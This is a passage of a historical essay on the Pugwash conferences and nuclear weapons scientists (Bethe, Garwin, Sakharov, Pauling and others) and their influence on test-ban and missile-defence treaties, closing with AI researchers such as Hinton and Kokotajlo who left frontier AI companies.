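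Rotblat believed the meeting went well because the participants trusted one another as scientists. About 70 percent were physicists, and many knew one another or had read one another's papers. Several had worked on the Manhattan Project, including Weisskopf, who had refused to work on the hydrogen bomb, and Szilard and Rabinowitch, who had protested in 1945 without leaving their jobs. Rotblat did not suggest that these choices affected how much colleagues trusted them.

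The historians Kraft and Sachse (2020) are more sceptical in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*. The founders claimed that scientists shared a common language and could set aside their national loyalties, at least during a conference. Kraft and Sachse call these claims myths, because participants often argued along national lines, but they think the myths were useful because such claims gave people a reason to attend and to come back after a bad meeting. This seems right, since reviewing papers together is good practice for judging whether instruments can detect a bomb test, but not for judging whether another government will keep a promise.

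Many other scientists were unconvinced. Paul Rubinson's chapter in Kraft and Sachse's *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (2020) describes two surveys from the late 1950s. Rabinowitch heard from 66 members of the US National Academy of Sciences, 13 of whom opposed the meetings because they distrusted Soviet intentions or doubted that scientists were qualified to discuss disarmament. Rotblat's first survey drew so few replies that he sent British scientists a second one asking why, and 90 percent responded. Forty-eight percent favoured Pugwash, 27 percent opposed it and 25 percent were indifferent. Explaining why they had ignored the first survey, 17.5 percent said they did not want to be involved in anything political, and 1.5 percent said they disliked the name.

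### How the meetings worked

The founders disagreed about whom they were trying to influence. Rotblat and Rabinowitch described three kinds of meeting and asked British and American scientists which they preferred. Szilard, who wanted to influence governments directly, argued for the smallest kind. Rabinowitch preferred meetings where scientists could clarify their own thinking. After two days of heated debate in December 1957, the committee decided to hold both kinds and to organise large public meetings only rarely.

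| Type | Purpose | Support in the survey | What it became |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: large | Pass resolutions addressed to the whole world | Very little | Occasional public events, such as one in Vienna in 1958 with nearly 10,000 people |
| B: smaller | Help scientists think through the social effects of their work | About half | The annual conferences |
| C: smallest | Discuss immediate political problems, mainly to influence governments | About half | Workshops on single topics, up to ten a year |

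The committee chose whom to invite, usually on a colleague's recommendation. Participants did not officially represent anyone. The committee kept journalists out, and nobody could attribute a remark to the person who made it. Hosts set aside small rooms for private conversations and organised dinners, picnics and walks on the beach. Officials in formal negotiations had to defend their governments' positions, but a scientist at Pugwash could try out an idea and drop it if the other side disliked it.

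The ideas discussed at Pugwash only mattered if someone took them home to people in power. Soviet participants could do this more easily than Western ones. The Soviet Academy of Sciences wanted its delegation to match the Western scientists in stature, so it sent some of its best people, including the physicists Igor Tamm and Lev Artsimovich and the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev. The state controlled them closely and debriefed them afterwards, which limited their independence but gave them direct access to the Kremlin. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista calls this the paradox of state strength. In a centralised system, scientists had less freedom to disagree, but those the leaders trusted could reach them more easily.

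Rotblat and Rabinowitch had no such access. Kraft and Sachse describe them as political outsiders whom their governments viewed with suspicion. They therefore recruited Westerners with official connections where they could. By the 1960s the Western participants included Jerome Wiesner, who became President Kennedy's science adviser; Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor and government consultant; and, from Britain, Solly Zuckerman and John Cockcroft, a leading figure in the country's nuclear programme. The organisers evidently did not expect their integrity alone to make governments listen.

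### Accusations of serving Soviet propaganda

The Soviet government promoted nuclear disarmament in the 1950s while rushing to match the American arsenal, so Western critics had some reason to suspect a conference that also promoted disarmament. They called Western participants Communists or, if that was plainly untrue, dupes.

The Soviet government tried to make use of Pugwash. In 1960 it invited the organisation to send delegates to a world disarmament congress in Moscow, and Aleksandr Topchiev, who led the Soviet group, presented the request. A few members of the Continuing Committee were inclined to accept. Rotblat objected that taking part in an obvious propaganda exercise would discredit them in the West, and the committee declined. Rotblat recalled that Topchiev then took him aside and thanked him warmly for opposing the proposal. Rotblat is the only source for the story, but it is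 plausible because Pugwash was useful to the Soviet government only as long as people in the West took it seriously.

In 1961 a US Senate subcommittee under Thomas Dodd, an anti-Communist Democrat, published a hostile report on Pugwash, arguing that Soviet participants arrived with a fixed political line and that Western scientists were no match for them. The report relied mostly on favourable articles in left-wing papers such as the *Daily Worker*, which could show that Communists liked Pugwash but not that they controlled it. Rubinson finds little sign that the report hurt the American group at first, though senators repeated its charges two years later.

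The scientists were sometimes too quick to dismiss such worries. In 1964 a working group at the Pugwash conference in Karlovy Vary, Czechoslovakia, unanimously opposed an American plan for a shared NATO nuclear force. Llewellyn Thompson, the State Department's senior specialist on Soviet affairs, complained of a "one-sided endorsement of Soviet policies". Bernard Feld, a physicist who helped lead the American group, thought the criticism unfair and close to paranoid. He replied that a small propaganda advantage for the Soviets was worth accepting for the chance to talk to influential scientists from Eastern Europe. That may have been a good argument, but the State Department wanted to deny Moscow any such advantage and was unlikely to accept it.

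### The break with Cyrus Eaton

Eaton caused Pugwash more trouble in America than any Soviet delegate did. He paid for all of the first two conferences, and his assistant, Betty Royon, ran the office. At the second, her staff and a young British radiobiologist, Patricia Lindop, handled nearly 1,000 pages of papers. Eaton also gave $10,000 of the $24,000 in donations the American group raised for the third conference, in Austria.

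He also liked publicity. In a television interview in May 1958 he cited the conferences as proof that Americans and Russians could get along, and he was soon exchanging letters with Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader. The Soviet government awarded him the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960. He kept holding his own gatherings at the lodge in Pugwash, and newspapers often confused them with the scientists' conferences. The American members feared that readers would take them for Eaton's puppets.

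In September 1960 a news agency quoted Eaton as saying that "his" conference would meet in Moscow because the State Department would not admit Chinese physicists. Rabinowitch and two colleagues replied with a public letter in the *Bulletin*. They wrote that Eaton had neither started the conferences nor decided what the scientists discussed, and that he would no longer pay for them. The committee also took the administrative work away from Royon. An attempt to drop the name Pugwash failed. The Soviet member Topchiev opposed discussing it, and the committee eventually settled for adding "Conferences on Science and World Affairs" to it.

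The break with Eaton was less complete than the letter implied. In 1963 Rabinowitch thought Eaton's presence at a conference in India would be disruptive, but conceded that he had a right to attend after giving so much money. In 1967, when the American group was short of funds for a conference in Sweden, a fundraiser asked Eaton for $10,000.

Russell became an embarrassment for similar reasons. Pugwash owed much of its early reputation to him, but his outspokenness became a handicap once it needed the trust of officials. He turned to civil disobedience against nuclear weapons in 1960 and later campaigned against the Vietnam War. In 1967 a colleague warned Feld that Russell's bad publicity was making it harder to get letters of support from senators and other influential people. The Continuing Committee also came to regard Szilard and the chemist Linus Pauling, another signatory of the Manifesto,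 as troublesome.

### How officials came to use Pugwash

American officials had little interest in Pugwash in the 1950s. In March 1960 Rabinowitch tried to win over George Kistiakowsky, President Eisenhower's science adviser, who had run the explosives work at Los Alamos. Kistiakowsky answered that he was not at all sure of the conferences' value.

The first big change came with the Moscow conference at the end of 1960. Wiesner attended and reported to the State Department that the Soviets were willing to work with President-elect Kennedy on a nuclear test ban. Weeks later, Wiesner became Kennedy's science adviser. Kennedy sent greetings to the conferences, and the American and British governments began to send advisers and defence experts.

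Evangelista found that in the early years the Soviet Foreign Ministry preferred peace organisations that were more openly friendly to Communism. Khrushchev eventually overruled the ministry, because Szilard had persuaded him of the value of Pugwash and of private contacts between American and Soviet scientists. Khrushchev does not seem to have held Szilard's wartime work on the American bomb against him.

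In 2001, Rotblat recalled that Western governments had eventually concluded that Pugwash was genuine and then tried to use it for their own purposes. The documents show that their attitude improved less steadily. In 1964 McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, refused to arrange a presidential greeting, joking that Pugwash would survive without the "banality" of another official blessing. A State Department official gave a different reason in a private note, writing that a message might expose Johnson to criticism from Congress in an election year. Johnson also disliked hearing from scientists about foreign policy, especially when many of them opposed the war in Vietnam.

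Even so, his administration did not cut off contact. In 1965 the British Foreign Office learned that the State Department discreetly briefed the American participants in Pugwash but sent no official representative, so that it could disown an unsatisfactory meeting. Before a 1963 conference, the Foreign Office had asked whether the Americans planned to convey official views there. Both governments evidently thought the meetings were worth trying to influence, even when they disliked the results.

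The physicist Alvin Weinberg explained the value of this to Feld in 1965. He thought Pugwash was most useful when it could test ideas that the State Department was discussing but had not yet adopted, so losing the department's interest would be very unfortunate. At the next conference, in Venice, Feld took more care to defend the official view than he otherwise would have, because he felt that Washington was treating the meeting as a test. Thompson still complained afterwards that the statements criticised only the United States.

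### The test ban of 1963

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, also called the Limited Test Ban Treaty. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. Nine of the first eleven Pugwash conferences had discussed a test ban, and much of the discussion was about how to detect violations.

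Wiesner is the best-documented link between Pugwash and the American government. After the second Pugwash conference, in 1958, he told Eisenhower's science advisers that a test ban would not endanger American security. Two years later he brought back his report from Moscow, and as Kennedy's adviser he pressed for the treaty. In a 1987 letter he described his contacts with Soviet scientists as "very important to me in my effort to achieve a nuclear test-ban". Rubinson thinks the Pugwash scientists' influence in Washington during the Cold War was greatest around the time of the treaty and only occasional before then.

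Wiesner's letter is good evidence that he found the contacts useful, but weaker evidence that they changed the outcome, because he wrote it more than twenty years later and was judging his own work. And he would have been Kennedy's science adviser, with strong views on a test ban, even if he had never been to a Pugwash conference.

The meetings did not always build trust. At Baden in 1959, American and Soviet scientists accused each other over the deadlock in the official test ban talks in Geneva. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, less than a year after the Moscow conference and as the scientists were gathering in Vermont. At the Senate hearings on the treaty, opponents claimed that Soviet scientists had lied to Wiesner in Moscow while their government was planning new tests. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, defended the treaty by saying it was "not standing upon the foundation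 of trust", and did not cite the friendships that scientists had formed.

The treaty also avoided the question on which Pugwash had spent most effort, which was how to verify a ban on underground tests. These are the hardest tests to tell apart from earthquakes, and the two sides could not agree on how many inspections to allow. Leaving underground tests out of the treaty removed the need for inspections. The discussions at Pugwash did not solve the problem, though they may have helped both governments understand it.

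There are at least two other good explanations for the treaty. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both governments into wanting an agreement. Public alarm about fallout had also been growing since 1954, partly because of Rotblat and other Pugwash scientists. Even the informal diplomacy did not depend on Pugwash. The historian Allen Pietrobon has shown that the American magazine editor Norman Cousins carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev from October 1962 to August 1963. Because Cousins had direct contact with both leaders in the decisive months, the case that he influenced the treaty is probably stronger than the case for any conference.

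### The missile defence treaty of 1972

There is a stronger case that Pugwash influenced the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, because the scientists had to change people's minds about missile defence. The treaty limited each superpower to two defensive sites with 100 interceptor missiles at each. The argument for limiting defences is that a country facing a good defence will build more missiles to get through it. The other side then needs a larger defence, and both end up with more weapons but no more safety. Such a limit can seem perverse at first, since defences cannot kill anyone until somebody attacks.

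American scientists put this argument to Soviet colleagues in 1964, adding that a determined enemy could defeat the defences anyway. A Physics Today article on Soviet-American contacts credits two of the Soviet scientists, Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, with helping to persuade their government. Artsimovich headed the Soviet fusion programme and sat on Pugwash's Continuing Committee, and Millionshchikov was a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Both were senior enough to reach influential people, and neither was known for refusing weapons work.

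Evangelista made the most detailed case for this influence in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), drawing on interviews with Soviet scientists and officials and on some archives. Kraft and colleagues consider it the seminal work on Pugwash. Bernd Kubbig (1998), a German political scientist, also studied the scientists' part in the treaty. He calls them "icebreakers" and concludes that the conferences were historically significant as a forum for communication but had clear limitations. Some of the important conversations took place in a smaller Soviet-American study group that had grown out of Pugwash. It is hard to divide the credit between the conferences and the study group, but the group's members might never have met without Pugwash.

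The timing leaves some doubt about whether the scientists changed the Kremlin's mind. Eight years passed between the conversations of 1964 and the treaty, and in June 1967 the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, was still arguing for missile defences to President Johnson. If the scientists did change Soviet policy, they did so slowly, and in the meantime Soviet officials had other reasons to reconsider. The defences were expensive and worked poorly, and the United States was developing missiles with several warheads that could overwhelm them.

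Another explanation gives most of the credit to experts in the United States, who had worked out the case against missile defence among themselves. The American government adopted it as the basis for negotiation, and Soviet officials could then have learned the argument from American diplomats. Pugwash could still have contributed, because a Soviet negotiator might have found the idea easier to accept if his own country's physicists had already endorsed it. Most plausibly, the Pugwash scientists made the Soviet government more willing to accept strict limits, but some agreement on missile defence might well have followed without them.

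### Praise and evidence

Politicians who praised Pugwash include Kissinger, the West German chancellor Helmut Schmidt and the last Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Their praise carries some weight because all three had been in a position to know. But a retired statesman loses nothing by praising a peace organisation, and general compliments do not show which decision the scientists affected. Wiesner's reports from 1958 and 1960 are better evidence because they record who told whom what, and were written before the outcome was known.

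Kraft and Sachse explain that few documents like these exist because Pugwash scientists preferred to discuss sensitive matters in person or by telephone, and because many government records on nuclear policy remain secret. They suggest that historians should worry less about influence in the narrow sense, and that the organisation's long life is one sign of its usefulness. Its long life is weak evidence, however, because organisations can survive on habit and the loyalty of their members. Evangelista, in his commentary on the same book, complained that many of its chapters were "curiously devoid of discussions about the actual impact" of Pugwash on war and peace.

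He also doubts that governments treated Pugwash as an authority. American officials often dismissed its advice as politically tainted, and China kept its scientists from attending between 1960 and 1985. When Bundy and others began planning a new East-West research institute in the late 1960s, the negotiators took care to avoid any association with Pugwash. Officials seem to have valued Pugwash much more for the chance to meet Soviet scientists and learn what they thought than for its recommendations.

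### The 1995 Nobel Peace Prize

In October 1995 the Norwegian Nobel Committee awarded the Peace Prize jointly to Rotblat and Pugwash for "their efforts to diminish the part played by nuclear arms in international politics" and eventually to eliminate those arms. "Their" refers to both Rotblat and Pugwash, so the citation fits their four decades of shared work much better than Rotblat's resignation in 1944, before Pugwash existed.

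The Nobel committee had plenty of later work to honour. Rotblat had been Pugwash's secretary from 1957 and its secretary general from 1959 to 1973. He chose participants, raised money, kept the peace between the Soviet and American groups, and wrote most of the early histories. Pugwash had also been nominated twice, unsuccessfully, for the Nobel Peace Prize in the 1960s, long before the public heard why Rotblat had left Los Alamos. Its supporters then clearly thought it deserved the prize without that story.

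By 1995 Rotblat's essay had been in print for ten years, and the Nobel committee announced its award about two months after the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima. The story of his departure may have made him more attractive as the individual winner. But he would have been the obvious candidate anyway, since Russell had died in 1970 and Rabinowitch in 1973, and nobody alive had done more to keep the conferences going.

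## Weapons builders who became arms-control advocates

Several of Rotblat's colleagues at Pugwash had helped to build hydrogen bombs. One was Richard Garwin, who took part in Pugwash from 1961 (Holdren, Jeanloz and von Hippel, *Remembering Richard Garwin, physicist and science adviser*, 2025). He had designed the first hydrogen device that the United States tested, and he never accepted moral responsibility for it. Officials usually gave more weight to people like Garwin than to scientists who had stayed out of weapons work, because the builders knew how the weapons worked and already had security clearances. This suggests that abstention was not the main source of scientists' influence with officials. Weapons builders could still lose their access by opposing their government, as Oppenheimer and Andrei Sakharov did.

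### Bethe and the "big hole"

Bethe refused to work on the hydrogen bomb in early 1950, but within two years he was one of its main builders. He led a theoretical group at Los Alamos and spent more than a year there between 1951 and 1953, according to Garwin and Gottfried's *Hans in War and Peace* (2005). In 1957 he became one of the first members of the President's Science Advisory Committee, and the American Institute of Physics lists him as a member until 1959.

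Bethe used the post to press for a ban on nuclear tests. Early in 1958 he chaired a working group on whether the United States could detect secret Soviet tests. According to the State Department record, the group could not agree whether a ban would help or hurt the country militarily. President Eisenhower still went ahead with a conference in Geneva that summer, where American, Soviet and other scientists discussed how to monitor a ban. Bethe attended as an adviser rather than a delegate because opponents of a ban objected to him.

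Teller's associates then thought of a way to cheat. If a country set off a bomb in the middle of a very large cave, the pressure would weaken before it reached the walls, and the seismic signal could be up to 70 times smaller. Bethe was sceptical, but he did his own analysis and found that they were right in principle.

The Americans chose Bethe to explain this "big hole" to the Soviets. Panofsky (2005) recalls their reasoning in a newsletter article, *An Episode among the Many Contributions of Hans Bethe*. They thought the Soviets might suspect them of trying to wreck the talks, but would probably take the problem seriously if they heard it from a meticulous physicist known to want a ban. The Soviets were stunned and asked about the Americans' motives, but they did not dispute the physics.

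Bethe had some moral authority here, since the Soviets had to trust his honesty as well as his calculations. He seems to have earned it by being accurate and openly favouring a ban. Panofsky does not mention Bethe's 1950 refusal. In the same newsletter, Edwin Salpeter, a Cornell colleague, attributes Bethe's prestige partly to his continued work on military problems. Bethe called himself a dove, "but I am a TOUGH Dove".

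His honesty also hurt his cause. The 1963 test ban treaty did not ban underground tests, partly because exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity would make such a ban harder to police.

### The campaign against missile defence

Bethe had more success with missile defence. In 1967 President Johnson decided to deploy a system against his science advisers' advice. Bethe and Garwin, who had both studied the subject for the government, published their objections in *Scientific American* in March 1968, after a security review. They explained how an attacker could fool the radars with decoys and other inexpensive countermeasures.

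The Army then made a serious mistake by choosing sites in the suburbs of big cities, where residents protested against having nuclear-armed interceptors nearby. Von Hippel's *Not just Oppenheimer* (2024) credits the article with making the technical case accessible to members of Congress, who had become interested because of the protests. The Nixon administration moved the sites and renamed the system, but it needed Vice President Agnew's tie-breaking vote to get the first two sites through the Senate. It then decided to trade the system away in talks with the Soviets, which led to the 1972 treaty.

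Von Hippel has spent much of his own career as this kind of adviser and campaigner, so he may be inclined to credit scientists, but his account credits the suburban residents at least as much. Gronlund (2023), in *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*, adds that the article influenced Soviet scientists, who had not at first accepted the case against defences.

### Seaborg at the Atomic Energy Commission

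Glenn Seaborg had more formal power than any of the others. He signed the Franck Report at 33. In 1949 he sat on Oppenheimer's advisory committee but missed its meeting on the hydrogen bomb. He wrote beforehand that he disliked the prospect of a huge effort to build the bomb, but could not conclude that the country should not make one. In 1961 he became chairman of the AEC, which made the country's nuclear weapons, and he stayed for ten years.

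Glenn Seaborg's dissent in 1945 evidently did not keep him out of office. As chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, he had the access that Franck had bargained for and never got. He supported the test ban and went to Moscow for the signing, but his job was to carry out the president's policy, so it is hard to identify anything in the treaty that was his doing rather than Kennedy's. The commission went on testing weapons underground throughout his decade there.

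### Garwin's secret

Garwin was 23 when Teller asked him in 1951 to turn the new idea for a hydrogen bomb into a detailed design. The New York Times' *A Scientist Fighting Nuclear Armageddon Hid a 50-Year Secret* (2025) reports that his four-page plan is still top secret. Presidents knew about his role, but most other people learned of it only in 2001, when the newspaper reported on an old recording in which Teller credited him. For half a century, then, his work on the bomb could help him with officials but hardly with the public.

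In July 1962 an American hydrogen bomb exploded about 250 miles above the Pacific. Streetlights went out in Hawaii, satellites failed, and Earth's radiation belts became more dangerous. The military was planning another test at more than 800 miles. Kennedy worried that the radiation had ruined his plan to send astronauts to the Moon, and Garwin told him the radiation might last from two to 20 years. In September the government cancelled the higher test. The New York Times calls the meeting with Garwin a likely turning point. It is plausible that the meeting influenced the cancellation, but the following year's test-ban treaty had many other causes.

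Garwin also belonged to JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the government. In August 1995, negotiators were arguing over whether a complete test ban should allow very small explosions. JASON reported that the United States could do without them, and days later President Clinton announced that he would seek a ban with no exceptions. Gronlund thinks the study strongly influenced Clinton's decision to sign the treaty in 1996. Garwin shared the credit with the rest of the group. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 despite his testimony.

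Garwin sometimes made his disagreements public. Holdren and colleagues write that he testified to Congress in 1970 and 1972 on subjects the advisory committee had advised Nixon about, including missile defence and a supersonic airliner. Nixon abolished the committee in January 1973, but Garwin kept advising the government for the rest of his life, probably because very few people knew as much as he did.

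Garwin says in The Last Word on Nothing's *Garwin Died* (2025) that somebody else would have designed the bomb, "probably a year later", and that it would have made no difference. He told The New York Times that he might have sped it up by a year or two. By his own estimate, then, he could have delayed the bomb by a year or two if he had stayed in Chicago. Even one year is probably longer than the delay that Bethe and the others caused by refusing in 1950.

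### How Oppenheimer lost his access

Oppenheimer's technical authority did not protect him. He was the main author of the 1946 report behind the American plan for international control, and for five years he was the government's leading technical adviser on nuclear weapons. In June 1954, after his security hearing, the AEC voted to withhold his clearance. His consulting contract was due to expire the next day, so the vote did more to discredit him than to protect secrets.

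Oppenheimer still understood the bomb as well as almost anyone, but without a security clearance he could no longer see the information an adviser needed. He did not become a public campaigner, and he did not sign the Russell-Einstein Manifesto or attend the first Pugwash conference.

Opposing the bomb was not enough to end a scientist's access. In 1949 Rabi condemned it in harsher words than Oppenheimer did, but went on to advise Eisenhower. Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Nineteen* cites an August 1956 conversation in which Eisenhower said the country could accept a test ban because Rabi had told him American weapons were better than Soviet ones. Rabi did not have Oppenheimer's left-wing past or as many powerful enemies.

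Scientists with access to the president did not always persuade him. When Khrushchev offered to stop testing, Eisenhower listened to the scientists who wanted him to accept but then sided with the Pentagon and the AEC, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The First Debate Over Downwinders*.

### Sakharov's two audiences

Andrei Sakharov joined the Soviet hydrogen bomb project in 1948 and thought of himself as a soldier in a scientific war. Shortly before the test of August 1953, he realised that his team had forgotten about fallout, and the authorities had to evacuate tens of thousands of people in a hurry. He later calculated that every megaton exploded in the atmosphere would eventually kill about ten thousand people.

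Sakharov first tried to change policy from inside. In 1961 he told Khrushchev that most of the large tests planned for that year were unnecessary. By his account, Khrushchev answered that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov. An essay in The New York Review of Books credits Sakharov's pressure with eventually contributing to the 1963 test ban treaty. That may be right, but Khrushchev had other reasons to sign by then.

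Sakharov went on designing bombs. In *Patriotic Work*, in the London Review of Books, Max Perutz describes a Kremlin banquet in 1962 at which Khrushchev and Leonid Brezhnev hugged Sakharov in thanks for a new and more powerful weapon. Perutz sees no sign that Sakharov ever asked whether it was wise to give these men such weapons. This is a fair challenge to Sakharov's moral standing, but it does not seem to have bothered his later readers in the West.

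In July 1968 The New York Times published Sakharov's essay on peaceful coexistence and intellectual freedom. The New York Review of Books attributes the essay's impact mainly to the discovery that its author had created the Soviet hydrogen bomb. Within a year, publishers around the world had printed more than 18 million copies. The Soviet government removed him from his job at the weapons laboratory, and he lost his remaining influence on officials. He won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975. In January 1980, after he criticised the invasion of Afghanistan, the government exiled him to the closed city of Gorky for nearly seven years.

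Partisan Review (1992) dates Sakharov's decision to challenge Soviet policy in public to 1973, which is too late given his 1968 essay. It also says that his failure to influence testing policy from inside pushed him towards that decision. Sakharov gained a public audience by breaking with the government, and the break was news because he had built the bomb. A Soviet physicist who had refused to build it would have had a much less newsworthy story and probably could not have made it public.

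### Kapitsa's quarrel with Beria

In August 1945 Pyotr Kapitsa joined the committee that ran the Soviet bomb project, under Stalin's police chief, Lavrenti Beria. That autumn he wrote twice to Stalin asking to leave. He complained that Beria was like a conductor who waved the baton but could not read the score. Stalin released him from the project in December.

Western newspapers later reported that Kapitsa had refused to work on nuclear weapons. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Dr. Kapitsa, Famed Jewish Scientist, Reported Now Free in Russia* repeated one such report after Stalin's death. But his letters, published in Moscow in 1989, contain no objection to a Soviet bomb. The historian David Holloway, writing in The New York Review of Books in 1990, concluded that Kapitsa objected to Beria's management and to copying the American design. According to the Federation of American Scientists,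 Kapitsa told the American physicist Herbert York that he had not acted for moral or political reasons.

Kapitsa may not have wanted to leave. Kozhevnikov (1991), in *Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government*, suggests that his threats to resign were rhetoric and that he hoped to get more power over the project. His complaint that he felt responsible for everything but could not do things his own way supports this reading.

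Beria asked Stalin for permission to arrest Kapitsa. Stalin refused, but agreed to remove him from his posts. In August 1946 Kapitsa lost his physics institute and his job running the oxygen industry, officially because of faults in his method of making oxygen. He spent about seven years in a laboratory at his country house studying energy beams for shooting down aircraft and missiles, which suggests that he did not object to all military work. He got the institute back in 1955.

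The government punished Kapitsa mainly for his feud with Beria, so his case is weak evidence of what happened to people who refused on principle. He still got credit in the West for a moral refusal he had not made, while almost nobody knew that Rotblat had left for reasons of conscience.

### Pauling's petition

Linus Pauling turned down Oppenheimer's invitation to run the chemistry work at Los Alamos. He did other war research, and accounts differ on whether he objected to the bomb or was simply busy, so he is not a clear case of conscientious objection.

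In 1957 Pauling began collecting scientists' signatures for an end to nuclear testing. About 2,000 Americans signed within two weeks, and the total later reached 11,000 worldwide. Gronlund lists Einstein among the signers, but Einstein died in 1955. Pauling argued that radioactive carbon from the tests would harm people for thousands of years. Kvant (2024), a Danish physics magazine, describes how he took his case to newspapers, radio and television, and appeared as an expert witness for people who blamed their illnesses on fallout.

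In 1960 a Senate subcommittee subpoenaed Linus Pauling and asked him whether Communists had helped with his petition against nuclear testing. Two years later he picketed the White House against new tests. *Out of the Nuclear Shadow* (2015) recounts that he picketed again the next day, then went inside for President Kennedy's dinner for Nobel laureates. He was invited because of his chemistry prize, and the invitation gave him no say in policy.

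Mian and colleagues describe Pauling and his fellow scientists as giving technical support to a public that already wanted the tests to stop, and think this helped make the 1963 treaty possible. That seems about right. Researchers had collected 320,000 baby teeth in St. Louis and found radioactive strontium in them, which was enough to worry parents there without a petition. But the parents still needed someone outside the government to explain what the strontium might do.

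### The seven compared

| Scientist | Weapons work | Technical authority | Access | One documented effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bethe | Built fission bombs; refused the hydrogen bomb, then helped build it | Led bomb theory at Los Alamos | White House committee and panels | Helped turn Congress against missile defence |
| Seaborg | Did plutonium chemistry; signed the Franck Report | Co-discovered plutonium | AEC chairman, 1961–71 | None clearly his own |
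| Garwin | Designed the first hydrogen device | Expert on almost every weapons question | Advised presidents for decades | Helped stop a high-altitude test in 1962 |
| Oppenheimer | Directed Los Alamos; advised against the hydrogen bomb | As great as anyone's | Leading adviser until 1954, then none | Shaped the 1946 plan for international control |
| Sakharov | Designed Soviet hydrogen bombs | Leading Soviet designer | Soviet leaders, until 1968 | Essay with more than 18 million copies in print |
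| Kapitsa | Left the Soviet project after four months | Great physicist, little bomb work | Letters to Stalin; lost his posts in 1946 | None on nuclear policy |
| Pauling | Declined to join Los Alamos | Strong on fallout, weak on bomb design | Almost none | 11,000 scientists signed his petition |

Seven people are far too few to show that building bombs gives scientists influence. They were also chosen because they became famous, so the comparison leaves out builders who spoke up but had no effect. It also leaves out most abstainers. Meitner and Rasetti stayed out of the bomb project and did not campaign on Pauling's scale, so there is little influence to measure. The Federation of American Scientists mentions other Soviet physicists, still unknown, who are believed to have refused weapons work and gone to labour camps. If they existed, they suffered far more than Kapitsa did for refusing,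 and had no influence.

Differences in talent also complicate the comparison between scientists who refused weapons work and those who did it. Fermi called Garwin the only true genius he had ever met, and officials might have wanted Garwin's advice even if he had never worked on a bomb. The country a scientist worked in matters too, as does the period. Kapitsa and Sakharov both lost their posts, but Sakharov could publish abroad and survive, which nobody could have done under Stalin. The two groups also overlap, since Bethe refused weapons work at one point and built weapons at another.

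The table is more useful for testing the strong claim that people had to give up weapons work before anyone would listen to them about arms control. Garwin's career is very hard to reconcile with that claim.

### Officials and the public

The comparison may favour the builders because it is based on treaties and cancelled tests. Builders may have had officials' attention, while people who stayed out may have taught the public to regard nuclear weapons as unacceptable. Over several decades, that change in public opinion could matter more.

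Officials wanted people who could see secret information and judge whether a system would work, and scientists usually got that knowledge and clearance by working on weapons. None of these cases shows an official trusting a scientist because he had refused weapons work. Bethe's refusal in 1950 seems to have done him no harm, but he was useful to officials because of his later work.

The claim about the public is weaker. Pauling reached a large audience through evidence about fallout and the prestige of a Nobel Prize, and probably few people signed his petition because he had turned down Los Alamos. Sakharov reached a larger audience as the creator of a hydrogen bomb, but Garwin's bomb did little for his public standing as a campaigner. Jeanloz (2025), in *Richard L. Garwin (1928-2025)*, writes that he was still better known for the 1952 test than for his decades of work on arms control.

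Because Pauling stayed outside the government, he had no clearance to lose and no secrets to protect. He was free to organise a petition and picket the White House in the same years that Bethe was sitting on committees. But any scientist without a government job had the same freedom, including the great majority who had never been asked to build a bomb. Government advisers sometimes spoke out too. In January 1962 Bethe said in a public speech that the value of nuclear tests had been grossly exaggerated. The N.Z. Press Association's *Value Of A-Tests Much Exaggerated* described him as an adviser to President Kennedy.

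Public pressure also had limits. Von Hippel's *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats* (2025) calls the 1963 treaty an environmental agreement rather than an arms-control one, because testing continued underground. He also thinks politicians are more likely to listen to scientists when the public is engaged. In his best example, missile defence, Congress took up the advisers' arguments only after suburban residents had protested.

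## AI researchers who left or declined frontier work

Researchers have also left companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and most could explain why straight away. The best known worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Some of their warnings reached enormous audiences, and in October 2026 three former researchers testified before the New York City Council. There is much less evidence that departures changed laws or AI systems. Protesting staff have had their clearest successes with their own employers, though one of those successes did not last.

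### Hinton and Kokotajlo

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google in May 2023 at 75. He wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, which he said had acted very responsibly. Lichtenberg writes in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026) that Hinton had also stopped believing general AI was decades away.

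Hinton gave up little by leaving Google at that age, but he hardly needed to make a sacrifice to be taken seriously. He already had as much technical authority as anyone in the field, and he won the Nobel Prize in Physics the following year. He revealed no secrets about Google. Since leaving, he has given many talks and interviews, and has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent.

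According to The New York Times, when people asked Geoffrey Hinton how he could work on something so dangerous, he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's remark about technically sweet ideas, but had stopped. He said he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. Ulam had used much the same argument to defend work on the hydrogen bomb.

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on forecasting and policy at OpenAI and left in April 2024, writing that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly when it built AI as capable as people. OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he estimated that the shares made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

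In May 2024 journalists published the terms. OpenAI then said it would not take back anyone's shares and released former staff from the promise. Kokotajlo kept his shares, but he had expected to lose them when he refused, so his refusal is still good evidence that he was sincere. It also helped change the company's behaviour, although the press coverage probably mattered at least as much. He later founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

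### Advertising, weapons and other grievances

Many people who left were not mainly worried about extinction, and some kept building frontier AI elsewhere. Jan Leike, who led an OpenAI team working on how to control future systems, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic within weeks. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left the same month and founded another AI company.

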